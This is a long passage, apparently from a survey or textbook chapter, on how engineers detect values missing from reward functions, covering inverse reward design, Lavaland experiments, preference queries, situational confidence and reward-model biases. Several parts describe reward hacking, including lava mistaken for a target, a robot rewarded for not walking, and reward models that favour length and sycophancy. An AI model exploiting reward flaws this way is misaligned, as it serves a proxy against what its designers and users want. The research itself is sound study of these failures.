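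The normalizing term Z(w) matters even in this small example. A candidate with penalties of 0.1 and 0.3 gives the paved route a total penalty of 0.4. Without Z(w), this candidate would get 37 times the weight of the written reward just because its numbers are smaller. Dividing by Z(w) removes that advantage and makes its likelihood 0.262, slightly below that of the written reward.

### Adding the owner's objection

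The next step, which is not part of the original method, treats the owner's objection to the shortcut as a second observation. At the new site, the shortcut crosses two paved cells and a flower-bed cell and passes a window, while the detour crosses four paved cells. Suppose the owner objects with probability 0.95 if the intended reward favors the detour and 0.05 if it favors the shortcut. Only the second and third candidates favor the detour, so each now has a probability of 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.05) = 0.487.

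Later the robot crosses a flower bed with no window nearby, again to save two paved cells. The owner objects again, and only the second candidate predicts this objection.

| Candidate | Prior | After the written reward | After the first objection | After the second objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| Plus 10 per flower-bed cell | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.487 | 0.948 |
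| Plus 10 for passing a window | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.487 | 0.050 |
| Paving and gravel swapped | 0.25 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

If the owner had watched the second route without objecting, that too would have been evidence, and the window's probability would have risen to about 0.90.

The 0.948 depends on the list of candidates, none of which penalizes both the flowers and the window. If the engineers add one that does and repeat the calculation with the same two objections, the flowers-only reward and the new one each get a probability of 0.487. The engineers can then be 97% sure that the flowers matter, but the chance that the window matters is still about 51%. To find out whether it does, they would need the robot to pass a window without crossing any flowers. If the owner was instead objecting to the robot's crossing a neighbor's land, the table would look the same, because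 the probabilities have to sum to 1 over whatever candidates the engineers thought of. The engineers need a separate check to detect that none of the candidates fits.

### Forgetting something in plain view

Suppose instead that the paved route at the design site also crossed a flower bed. An engineer who wanted a penalty of 10 for flowers would have counted 14 for that route and 6 for the gravel, and so would have wanted the robot to take the gravel. But the written reward sends it over the flowers. The same calculation now gives the flower-bed candidate a probability of about 1 in 5,000.

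Inferring indifference from the omission is sensible if the engineers watched the robot cross the flower bed and were content. It is badly wrong if they weren't paying attention, or if they could see the omitted value but not measure it. The designers of the recommendation system described by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell left out community well-being because it was hard to measure, although their users' well-being was at stake from the beginning. Inverse reward design would treat that omission as strong evidence that the designers didn't care about it.

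A lower β makes the method less confident. At 0.1, the flower-bed candidate keeps a probability of 18%. But β models mistakes as random slips, and forgetting flowers is more likely to be a habit that recurs at every site. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of error is simple and leave systematic mistakes for later work. For now, the method is much better at finding values that the design site gave people no reason to mention than at finding ones they overlooked.

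### Why the normalizing term is hard to compute

You can calculate Z(w) by hand with four possible rewards and two routes. But with 50 features and only ten possible values for each weight, the designer could have written 10⁵⁰ different rewards, and each one requires solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would do under it. Because Z(w) depends on the candidate, the whole sum must be recalculated for every candidate. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable.

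Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. The first, Sample-Z, draws a random sample of rewards, finds the robot's behavior under each, and sums over the sample. They found that including the candidate itself in the sample helped.

The second, MaxEnt-Z, replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over routes, raised to the power β:

Z(w) ≈ (Σ exp(w · φ(ξ)))^β, summing over every route ξ.

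This approximation turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out what it would do at the design site under the written reward, treats that behavior as β expert demonstrations, and infers a reward from them. For the delivery robot, the first three candidates again get about a third each, and the swapped reward gets about 1 in 58,000. The approximation is convenient, but it shows that the written reward contributes little beyond the behavior it produces, so all the ambiguities of inferring a reward from behavior remain.

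The prior also needs attention, and one of the paper's conference reviewers asked what designers should do about it (NeurIPS, 2017). It matters most where the evidence doesn't distinguish between the possibilities. Neither the design site nor the owner's first objection helps tell flowers from windows, so an engineer who began by thinking flowers nine times as likely would still think so after both.

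### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid-world version of their example of a robot that drives into lava on its way to a target. The map used for writing the reward was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In four versions of the experiment, the researchers compared a robot that took the written reward literally with robots that used inverse reward design and planned cautiously. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

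| Version | What the robot can detect | How the written reward fails |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | The design map never tested the weight on lava |
| Reward hacking | Three indicators from each of two sensors, which agree on the design map | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers whose typical values depend on the terrain | A reward fitted to dirt, grass and target gives lava an arbitrary score |
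| Classifier | Labels from a classifier trained on dirt, grass and target | The classifier may label lava as the target |

In the first two versions, inverse reward design kept the robot off the lava and made it less likely to head for the deceptive cells. The problem is easy in these versions because a robot with a lava indicator already has the right feature and lacks only the weight for it.

The third version has no lava indicator, and the simulated designer has forgotten that lava might exist, but the results essentially matched those of the first two. Suppose that one of the 50 numbers is always zero on dirt, grass and the target, but 5 on lava. Nothing on the design map limits the weight on that number, so the posterior includes some rewards that give lava a very high score and others that give it a very low one. A cautious robot avoids a lava cell because its score varies so widely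 among these rewards, even though the robot doesn't recognize it as lava.

The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier labels each cell before the reward scores it, and there is a fair chance that it will label at least one lava cell as the target. Inverse reward design also did worse because it searched for a weighted sum of the raw numbers that would reproduce behavior based on the classifier's labels, and those labels are not a weighted sum of the raw numbers.

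All of these experiments used small simulated worlds and simulated designers. One of the conference's reviewers was enthusiastic but wanted to see the method applied to a real problem, with a reward obtained from a person.

### Acting on the uncertainty

The posterior alone does not keep a robot off the lava. Suppose the delivery robot's candidate reward functions were equally likely to subtract or add 10 points for a flower-bed cell. A robot that maximized the average reward would value flowers at zero, as the written reward did, and take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot sample candidates and choose the route with the best worst case. The delivery robot would lose 12 points at worst on the shortcut and always 4 on the detour, so under this rule it takes the detour before anyone complains.

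The robot would also take the detour if its owner loved to see robots among the tulips, because a robot that plans for the worst case avoids anything whose value the design site didn't settle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as the lava.

A subtler difficulty with worst-case planning, which the paper discusses in an appendix, is that the robot's choice can depend on the reference point for the rewards. Suppose one candidate reward function scores two routes at 6 and 1, and another scores them at 2 and 3. The worst cases are 2 and 1, so the robot takes the first route. If scores are instead measured relative to the second route, the first route scores 5 under one candidate and −1 under the other, while the second scores 0 under both. The worst cases are now −1 and 0, so the robot switches routes, even though the difference between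 the routes is the same as before under each candidate. The designer therefore has to choose a reference point. In Lavaland, the average behavior on the design map worked best, perhaps because the test maps were so similar to it.

Taking the worst case separately at each step also worked better than taking it once for the whole route. A limited sample might not include any single candidate reward function that gives a low reward to every dangerous terrain. When the robot takes the worst case at each step, it needs only one candidate that gives a low reward to the cell in front of it.

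The uncertainty also helps with diagnosis, because it identifies the weights that the design site never tested, and an engineer can compare those with the features of the new site. But this comparison only produces a list of features whose weights shouldn't be trusted. At the delivery robot's new site, the list would include flower beds, windows, manhole covers and the neighbor's land, and the method can't show which of these is a value the engineers omitted.

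### Asking about rewards nobody would choose

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, tried to reduce the uncertainty by asking the designer questions. In their example, a program buys plane tickets for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the best available flight, a $7 nonstop, and thinks she is finished. But she has forgotten to account for overnight flights, so the program buys one the next time.

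Alice's finished reward shows only which flight was best. Mindermann and colleagues learn more from the same flights by asking her to choose between rewards that would each lead to a worse one. One would lead to a $6 flight with an overnight leg, and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, so the program can infer that avoiding the overnight leg is worth more than $2 to her. At each step, the method picks the question whose answer should be most informative about the intended reward.

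They tested this on simulated designers in two settings: a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. After as few as five questions, even asking about small, randomly chosen sets of rewards led to better decisions in new environments than the original method did, and well-chosen questions improved decisions further. The questions can also be simpler than the reward being inferred. Simulated designers who adjusted only weighted sums gave enough information to infer a reward that depended on pairs of features.

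In that last experiment, a version that wrongly assumed the intended reward was a weighted sum produced a very narrow posterior but made poor decisions. An engineer who saw only the posterior would have thought the inference was going well.

The questions do not solve the delivery robot's problem. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. Alice's flights included an overnight one from the start, even though no sensible reward would have picked it. But the robot's design site had no flower beds on any route, so the owner's answers to questions about that site could not show what the owner thought of flower beds.

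### A separate reward for each site

Designers can also write a separate reward for each environment instead of one reward that works in all of them. The method in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) treats each written reward as evidence about the same intended reward, multiplies the likelihoods, and plans with the average reward under the resulting posterior.

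This is different from averaging the rewards. Suppose the engineers write no flower penalty for the first site, which has no flowers, and a penalty of 10 for the second. The average is 5. But the likelihood from the first site is the same for every flower penalty, so all the evidence about flowers comes from the second.

These experiments, unlike the others, involved real people. In one study, 30 participants set reward weights for a robot on a grid, and in another, 60 set them for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing one joint reward. It also led to 69.8% less regret, the amount by which the true reward a robot earns in a new environment falls short of the best possible. Some of the improvement might have come from the inference rather than from dividing the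 work, so the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the joint rewards in the grid study. That helped, but separate rewards still did better.

The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With only two, the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five, each environment was as hard as the joint problem.

Ratner and colleagues also found that participants had more difficulty with environments where few rewards produced the right behavior, but that these environments led to better rewards overall. Getting the behavior right in such an environment rules out more of the wrong rewards. An engineer investigating an omission should therefore prefer sites where the system must make trade-offs among flowers, windows and gravel to sites where nearly any reward would work.

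These studies show that people can set weights more easily one environment at a time, but they do not test whether people would notice an omission, which is a serious limitation for anyone looking for missing values. The researchers showed participants the path the robot ought to take and asked them to find weights that produced it. This gave everyone the same goal, but it also meant that nobody had to remember that the vase mattered.

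### When the designer is wrong about the world

All these methods look for a single intended reward, which Mechergui and Sreedharan consider a mistake. Their alternative, expectation alignment, starts from the outcomes people expect, such as the robot reaching one place and staying out of another. People write a reward that they believe, given their picture of the world, will bring these outcomes about. The reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal for it in the real world violates an expectation. Their earlier paper, *Goal Alignment* (2024), had already called such mismatches between expected and actual behavior an overlooked cause of misspecification.

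Mechergui and Sreedharan's main theorem is that, for some combinations of how a person pictures the world, how the world really is, and a set of expectations, no reward can both satisfy the person and meet the expectations. The proof uses the supervisor who has confused two switches and thinks, for example, that the left one leads to the safe state when the right one does. They conclude that this rules out methods such as inverse reward design, which look for a single reward that applies in both the pictured world and the real one.

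The example supports a narrower conclusion. In the paper's formal setup, a reward applies to an action taken in a state, and the two end states have no actions, so the supervisor can score only the switch presses. If the supervisor could award a point for reaching the safe state, the machine would press the right switch, because it knows how the switches work. The same reward would then work under both views of the world.

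Inverse reward design can also handle some false beliefs. It defines the design site as the world in which the designer believes the robot will operate, and that belief could be wrong. In the supervisor's imagined world, "press the left switch" and "reach the safe state" require the same behavior. A reward for pressing the left switch is therefore equally good evidence for both, just as the written reward was for the candidates with and without a flower penalty. Asking the supervisor one question would show which was intended. But to use the method this way, an engineer has to know what the supervisor believes, and the Lavaland experiments assumed that the designer's map was accurate.

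### Finding the expectations

Mechergui and Sreedharan do offer a practical four-step algorithm for dealing with false beliefs. They assume that the person's picture of the world is known, and that the person's expectations consist of places to visit and places to avoid.

1. In the person's picture, find every state that no optimal policy visits. Any of these might be forbidden. A state that some optimal policy does visit can't be, because the person would have rejected the reward.
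2. Find every state that all optimal policies visit. Any of these might be a goal.
3. In the real world, look for a policy that visits all the possible goals and avoids all the possibly forbidden states. If one exists, use it.
4. Otherwise, find the policy with the smallest violations, ask the person about the states involved, update the lists and try again.

Each search is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

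Suppose the engineers wrongly believe that a fence surrounds the flower bed at the new site. They therefore think the detour is the only route, so any of its cells could be a goal and the flower bed could be forbidden. The real robot could take the shortcut, but it finds that the detour satisfies every expectation they might have, and takes it without asking. If roadworks close the detour, the robot has to ask whether it should stay off the flower bed. By asking, it identifies a value that the reward function may have omitted, which inverse reward design alone does not do.

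The researchers tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid, with simulated people whose maps were slightly wrong. It asked an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions, depending on the grid, and its average time was under four minutes even on the slowest grid. By design, it never violated an expectation as long as the person's answers were correct. A baseline labeled inverse reward design violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations.

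That comparison is weak evidence about inverse reward design. The baseline skipped the posterior to save computing time, so it had none of the uncertainty that makes the original method cautious. Instead, it gave a high reward to every possible goal and a negative one to every possibly forbidden state, and then maximized the total. It also could not make queries, while the new algorithm could query any state and always got the right answer. Active inverse reward design, which also makes queries, would have been a fairer baseline.

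*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the strong assumption that the algorithm has access to the person's beliefs. In its example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum, expecting to cross the river and walk through the city center. The tourist mentions neither because both seem unavoidable, but the system's model includes the metro, and it plans a route that misses both.

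Their method starts with a set of beliefs the person might hold. For each belief, it finds the bottlenecks, the places every successful route would have to pass through if that belief were true. People have no reason to request something they think is bound to happen, so each bottleneck may be an unstated wish. If one plan can include all the bottlenecks, the system asks no questions. Otherwise, it asks first about the ones it cannot reach, because no plan is safe until it knows whether those matter. On most of the larger grids, this took about 3 questions, while a system that asked about every bottleneck needed nearly 12. Tulli and colleagues ran only three trials per configuration and have not yet tested the method with people.

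### What remains of inverse reward design

The central idea has lasted better than the original algorithm. Engineers can use it without calculating a posterior, by listing the features of the new site that never affected a choice at the design site and not taking their absence from the written reward as evidence that they don't matter.

Researchers have also found simpler ways to keep track of several candidate rewards. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) keeps the whole region of weights that fit what people have said, and uses their answers to preference questions to narrow it. If the delivery robot's penalties are p for paving, g for gravel, f for the flower bed and n for the window, then choosing the paved route at the design site means that 4p < 2g, and the owner's first objection adds f + n > 2p. This region is easier to compute than a posterior, but because its limits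 are strict, one mistaken answer can permanently exclude the right reward. With a posterior, the mistake would only make that reward less likely.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with the written reward and corrects it. People compare the trained system's behavior with that of a reference system, and the method changes the reward only for steps that the written reward had scored too highly. This could stop the delivery robot from taking the shortcut without anyone deciding whether the flowers or the window was the problem. That is an advantage for a team that needs a working robot, but it doesn't identify which value the written reward left out.

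Language models have changed the problem more than any of these refinements. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) lists inverse reward design alongside Eureka, a system that writes reward code from a description in ordinary language. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Anca Dragan, one of the inventors of inverse reward design, recalled the old worry that a robot told to clean a room would clear away a house of cards because nobody had mentioned it. Dragan said that Google's model Gemini, if asked, would identify the house of cards as something the person probably cares about. Dragan now worries more that a system will correctly predict what people would mind and still pursue something else because training rewarded it.

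For the delivery robot, a language model could supply much of what inverse reward design lacks. It could list flowers, noise and the neighbor's land as things the reward might have left out, and it would probably rank all three above manhole covers. That ranking would be a far better prior than giving every candidate equal probability. But it would reflect owners in general, and this owner might not care about the flowers because they plan to dig up the bed.

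## Asking people to name the missing value

Inverse reward design compares only the candidates that somebody has listed. If the owner's real objection was to the robot crossing a neighbor's land, and nobody thought to list that, the method cannot identify it. The engineers first have to discover that their list is incomplete, and then somebody has to supply the missing entry.

### When no candidate fits

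Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a measure of how well any of a robot's candidate objectives explains what a person does. They call it situational confidence. Let θ be the weights in a candidate objective and Φ(x) the features of a path x. The method assumes that a person who guides the robot chooses path x with probability

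P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ · Φ(x)) ÷ Σ exp(−β θ · Φ(x′)),

where the sum covers every possible path x′. The minus sign is there because the objective is a cost. As in inverse reward design, β is zero for random choices and grows as the person more reliably picks what the candidate ranks best.

Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights θ, so the robot keeps a probability for every pair of θ and β. When one candidate θ explains the person's choices, it gets most of the probability, with a high β. When none does, the most likely β is low for every θ, and the robot can stop and ask for help. All candidates must have weights of the same overall size, because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β.

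For example, suppose the delivery robot's only features are paving and gravel, with a penalty of 1 per paved cell. The owner steers it off the shortcut, which has two paved cells, and onto the detour, which has four. The probability of that choice is 1 ÷ (1 + e²), or 12%, at a β of 1, and 45% at a β of 0.1. If the robot initially gave these two values of β equal probability, three corrections like this would make the lower value about 54 times as likely as the higher. Changing the paving penalty would not help, since any positive penalty favors the shortcut. Engineers could reach the same conclusion by checking for contradictory inequalities, but this method allows for an owner who sometimes makes mistakes.

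### The cup and the table

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on a robot arm moving a cup from a shelf to a table. The arm could consider three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table, and its closeness to a laptop. After a computer-generated demonstration of keeping the cup low, the arm assigned most of the probability to the correct candidate, at the highest β available. A real person's less tidy demonstration also favored the table feature, but at a lower β. The researchers then generated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, a feature the arm could not consider. The probability spread almost evenly over all the candidates, at the lowest values of β.

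People can also correct the arm by pushing it while it moves, and then there is no time for the full calculation. The robot instead works out how the push changed the features it has, and finds the gentlest push that would have changed them equally. If u is the actual push and u* the gentlest one, the estimate is

β = k ÷ 2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²),

where k is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary and λ is a constant for the cost of effort. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table will push straight down, so u and u* are almost the same and β is high. If a mostly sideways push happens to lower the cup a little, there was a much easier way to lower it, and the person probably wanted something else. In an earlier paper, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe a woman who pushes the arm away from her body. A robot without this check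 concludes that she wants the cup closer to the table.

In the user study, 12 people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the arm lacked the feature they were trying to correct. On those tasks, the arm ended up closer to the desired behavior when it estimated β than when it trusted every push. On the other tasks, the two methods did about equally well. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes when the arm estimated β, but they did not rate it significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted. That makes sense, because the method detects that a feature is missing but doesn't identify it, so the robot can only ignore the push and the cup stays at the wrong angle.

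The method can also fail to detect an omission, which Bobu and colleagues consider perhaps its biggest limitation. When the hypothesis space is rich, some candidate may explain a person's input fairly well even though the real reason is missing, and the robot treats the remaining mismatch as noise. This happened even with only three features when participants started from a different position. They were keeping the cup away from their bodies, but some of their paths also stayed clear of the laptop, and from a path like that the arm confidently inferred that they were avoiding the laptop. Adding the other participants' paths lowered its confidence. The remedy is to collect more, and more varied, input until no single wrong candidate can explain all of it.

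The other limit for diagnosis is that low confidence may mean the model of the person is wrong. When participants tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, whereas the mathematically ideal path drops it to the table at once and keeps it there. The arm had the right feature, but a single human demonstration still fit every candidate reward poorly. An engineer who saw that result might search for a missing value when none was missing. The delivery robot would have the same difficulty with an owner who steered carelessly.

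If a feature is missing, the robot can ask a person to teach it that feature. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a robot that detects a missing feature asks for feature traces, which *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) defines as movements along which the feature steadily decreases. To teach distance from a laptop, a person starts the robot's arm right above the laptop and leads it away until they are comfortable with the distance. The owner could start the delivery robot in the middle of the flower bed and lead it out. The owner can teach a feature this way without being able to put it into words, but they must already know what it is.

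### Which features did the person neglect?

Sometimes the right feature is on the list, but the person's demonstrations contain almost no information about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot learns to keep the cup level, but it travels uncomfortably close to the laptop.

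Their method measures how much each feature varies. Suppose the owner guides the delivery robot along five routes. It passes the occupied window at 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.0 meters, and the flower bed at 0.5, 4, 2, 6 and 1 meters. The variance is 0.005 for the window and 5.2 for the flower bed, so the owner was evidently paying attention to the window. The flower bed's variance is harder to interpret, because the owner may not care about the flower bed or may have been too busy with the window to think about it.

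Merker and colleagues express the ambiguity between indifference and neglect by giving each feature its own β. The person's choices depend only on the product of β and the feature's weight, so they look the same whether the weight is zero (indifference) or β is zero (neglect). More demonstrations of the same kind can't separate the two, so the robot has to ask.

1. Calculate the variance of each feature across the person's demonstrations.
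2. Compare it with simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator either did or did not attend to that feature. A spread that is wide for one feature may be normal for another.
3. Find the set of neglected features that best explains all the variances.
4. Name those features to the person, and ask for new demonstrations that focus on them.
5. Estimate the weights from both sets of demonstrations, relying on the new ones for the named features and on the old ones for the rest.

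The second step matters if the surroundings leave little room for variation. If every path on a site passes the flower bed at the same distance, the variance will be low whether or not the owner cares, and the simulations will show that the low variance is uninformative.

In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, the method generally recovered the intended reward faster than asking about features at random. Neglecting a feature did not always hurt performance much. When the simulated person ignored the cup's height above the table, the arm did well from the start, because paths that were good on the other three features happened to be good on height too.

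### Is it enough to watch the robot fail?

Merker and colleagues then ran a study with 12 people and a real robot arm. They gave every participant the same four objectives: hold the mug level, carry it low over the table, keep away from the laptop, and keep away from people. The robot had learned from demonstrations that neglected one of these objectives, and each participant gave new demonstrations under three conditions. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the full difference between the worst and best available paths.

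| What the participant received before demonstrating | Average change |
|---|---|
| Only a request to show the robot the task | −0.018 |
| A chance to watch the robot do the task its own way | −0.016 |
| A statement naming the feature the robot was unsure about | +0.021 |

The middle figure matters most for anyone trying to diagnose a reward from the behavior it produces. Watching the robot's faulty behavior was no better than seeing nothing, and the difference was far from significant. In both conditions, the new demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse on average. The participants knew all four objectives and knew that the robot was bad at the task, which engineers usually don't. Yet after watching it, they often picked the wrong objective to emphasize. Finding the right one would presumably be even harder without a list to choose from.

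Much of the gain, though, came from the calculation in the fifth step. When the robot names the laptop, the method can assume that the next demonstrations are about the laptop and use them to learn only the laptop's weight. Without this adjustment, the same demonstrations changed the reward by −0.017, no better than the others. When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three conditions, as if they knew what everyone had been attending to, the differences were no longer statistically significant. So the −0.016 doesn't directly measure how badly people diagnose a fault. Participants' reports of what they had emphasized are better evidence. After hearing the feature named, they overwhelmingly reported emphasizing it, while after watching the robot they frequently reported emphasizing something else.

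Five participants preferred watching, five preferred the named feature, and two preferred no guidance. Those who liked watching said the robot's path gave them something concrete to fix, and one explained that it was easier to make a small change to an existing path. People can make such a change without knowing which objective the robot had neglected.

The explanations in the study always named the right feature, so the results don't show what happens when the variance calculation picks the wrong one. Because the researchers had told participants to care about all four objectives, the study also couldn't test whether asking distinguishes a feature someone neglected from one they don't care about, which was the reason for asking. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask whether the feature matters at all.

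Even a correctly named feature could be misunderstood. When the robot was "uncertain" about the laptop, some participants showed it how to keep a safe working distance and came closer than before, while others moved the arm as far from the laptop as they could.

### Asking people to choose

Asking for more demonstrations means more work for someone who has already struggled to demonstrate the feature. *Asking Smarter Questions*, a later paper by the same three researchers, proposes preference questions instead, in which a person only picks the better of two paths. The method starts with the same diagnosis. It keeps the demonstrations' evidence about the features people attended to, discards their apparent evidence about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then chooses the question whose answer should be most informative. Most of the remaining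 uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the questions concentrate on those.

If the owner's demonstrations had covered paving and gravel well, for instance, the delivery robot would not ask about either. It might instead offer two routes over the same surface, one beside the flower bed and the other under the window.

In simulation, this approach did up to 30.8% better than a standard method that treats the demonstrations as reliable on every feature. The largest gap came after four questions, in a kitchen scene where the demonstrations had neglected both the robot's distance from a person and whether its utensil pointed at that person. The advantage averaged 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, across all 20 combinations of scenes and neglected features.

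In a study with 12 people, the targeted questions led to a better reward, and so did telling participants which feature to attend to. The two together helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. In this study, the researchers supplied the correct neglected feature. In the simulations, the method had to identify it, and it sometimes marked a well-demonstrated feature as neglected. It then discarded good information and needed several answers to recover it.

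Focusing on one feature also has a drawback, because people who attend only to the laptop reveal nothing about how much it matters compared with keeping the cup upright. In simulations with a single neglected feature, naming it improved the reward over the first few questions, but the reward then got worse. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them personally. An engineer who has learned that the owner cares about the flowers therefore still needs to ask how long a detour the owner would accept to avoid them.

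### Language models as a source of candidates

Variance and preference questions work only on features already on the list. A language model can easily add to the list because it was trained on a great deal of text about what people object to.

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model in a loop. The robot computes its best path under the current reward. The language model compares that path with one a person demonstrated and names the feature most likely to explain the difference. It then writes code to measure the feature, and the robot estimates new reward weights. The loop repeats if the robot's best path still differs too much from the person's. For the delivery robot, the model would compare the shortcut with a detour the owner had demonstrated. The detour gives the model an example of what the owner wanted,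 which the robot's behavior alone does not provide.

The method worked well on small grids where the robot had to avoid a stove, avoid lava or fetch water. When the researchers moved the goal, the robot still earned 99% to 100% of the best possible reward on all three. But most readers could probably guess these requirements without a demonstration. The stopping rule in the simulations also compared paths on the true features, which engineers looking for an omitted value do not have. Peng and colleagues say that, ideally, a person would judge whether the robot's behavior was right.

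A language model can also question people directly. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address. It asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented cases for people to judge. The experiments involved 388 participants across all methods. GPT-4 often predicted people's later decisions better from these interviews than from descriptions they had written themselves, and participants reported that the questions raised considerations they had not anticipated. This suggests that a question can remind someone of a value they would otherwise have left out. The owner might never think to mention the neighbor's land, but would answer at once if asked whether the robot must stay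 on the property.

A reward can be wrong even when its writer names the right features. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports that a language model, asked to write a reward for a walking robot, correctly chose forward speed, upright posture and torso height, but combined them in a way that rewarded the robot for not walking. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) found a similar weakness in simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic. Even with an extremely detailed description of the intended reward, a language model often wrote one that ranked outcomes poorly.

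In one study, two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discussed what people might want and turned it into a short list of measurable features. Comparisons between imagined outcomes then set each feature's weight. In most cases, the resulting reward matched the intended one more closely than a reward written all at once by a model. The comparisons came from the known reward or from another language model, so the study does not show whether real people could make them.

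Its discussion step can also hide omissions, because the two models keep only objectives that the available data can measure. They might well leave out community well-being, just as the designers of the recommendation system did. For diagnosis, it would be better to keep a list of the objectives the models rejected.

Language models may also suggest only the obvious. Merker and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to remove irrelevant features before looking for neglected ones. They instructed it to judge whether a typical person would expect ignoring the feature to commonly cause a clearly undesirable outcome, and to reject anything doubtful. This is a sensible way to avoid needless questions about a fork or an apple on the table, but it would also reject most wishes peculiar to one person, such as an owner's wish to keep the robot off the patch of lawn where a dog is buried.

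A person's instruction helps the model only with what it covers. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model marks which features an instruction makes relevant, and training discourages the learned reward from depending on the others. This method predicted simulated people's preferences at least as well as feeding the instruction to the reward model. But if the instruction omits a value, the language model may well leave it unmarked.

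These experiments used fairly conventional values, such as keeping coffee away from laptops, so we can't infer much from them about how often a language model would find an unusual one. Engineers can use situational confidence as a partial check on the model's suggestions. If the owner's corrections remain unexplained after the suggestions are added, the list of features is probably still incomplete. A good fit is weaker evidence that the list is complete when the list is longer, because some combination of fifty suggested features will probably match three or four corrections by chance.

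## Recovering what a language model's training rewarded

An engineer can read the delivery robot's reward, but usually not a language model's, which comes from people's choices, AI judges, automatic checks or some mixture of these. The engineer must therefore first find out what the reward favors. Finding what is missing then requires comparing this with what the designers wanted.

### What a learned score conceals

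Researchers call the model that learns to score answers a reward model. The usual training method adjusts its scores, r, so that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If people choose response A over response B 73% of the time, the reward model's scores for the two end up about 1 apart. That gap depends on how often people preferred A, not why. They may have liked its accuracy, its length or its confident tone, and the reward model can learn to reward any feature that was more common in the responses people chose.

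Other sources of reward leave out different things. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues point out that an AI judge passes on its blind spots, and a checker that looks only at final answers ignores how the model reached them. A flawed proxy may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

Researchers have found some of these faults by testing reward models directly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured biases in five high-quality reward models. The models still had problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (a preference for answers that agree with the user), which earlier work had tried to fix. They also favored the styles of particular language models and were sensitive to the order of answers.

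*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that the models it tested preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time, but this is not necessarily a fault, since people may like structure too. Stronger evidence of a fault is that, across all the biases in the study, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. This comparison still assumes that the majority wanted the right thing, which is doubtful for a bias like flattery.

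*RewardExplainer* (2026) generates plain-language explanations of a reward model's preferences and filters them by testing altered answers. From 50 pairs of responses, it identified six features that a language model might exploit, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and quantified uncertainty. Fine-tuning on data built from these findings made three reward models more resistant to such cues. But quantified uncertainty is useful in some answers, such as weather forecasts, so someone has to judge whether the reward model is responding to honest estimates or to percentages added for show.

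### A wrong reward with nearly the same behavior

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) found that a system can perform well even when the learned reward it was trained on computes the wrong thing. Engineers who judge the reward by the system's performance instead of inspecting it can therefore miss the error.

The researchers used a small grid where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block, which appears in either the top left or the bottom right corner. A neural network learned to predict this reward from images of the grid before and after each move. To calculate the true reward, it would have needed the earlier image to locate the goal and the later one to check whether the agent covered it. But when the researchers measured how much each pixel affected the output, the network relied almost entirely on the later image.

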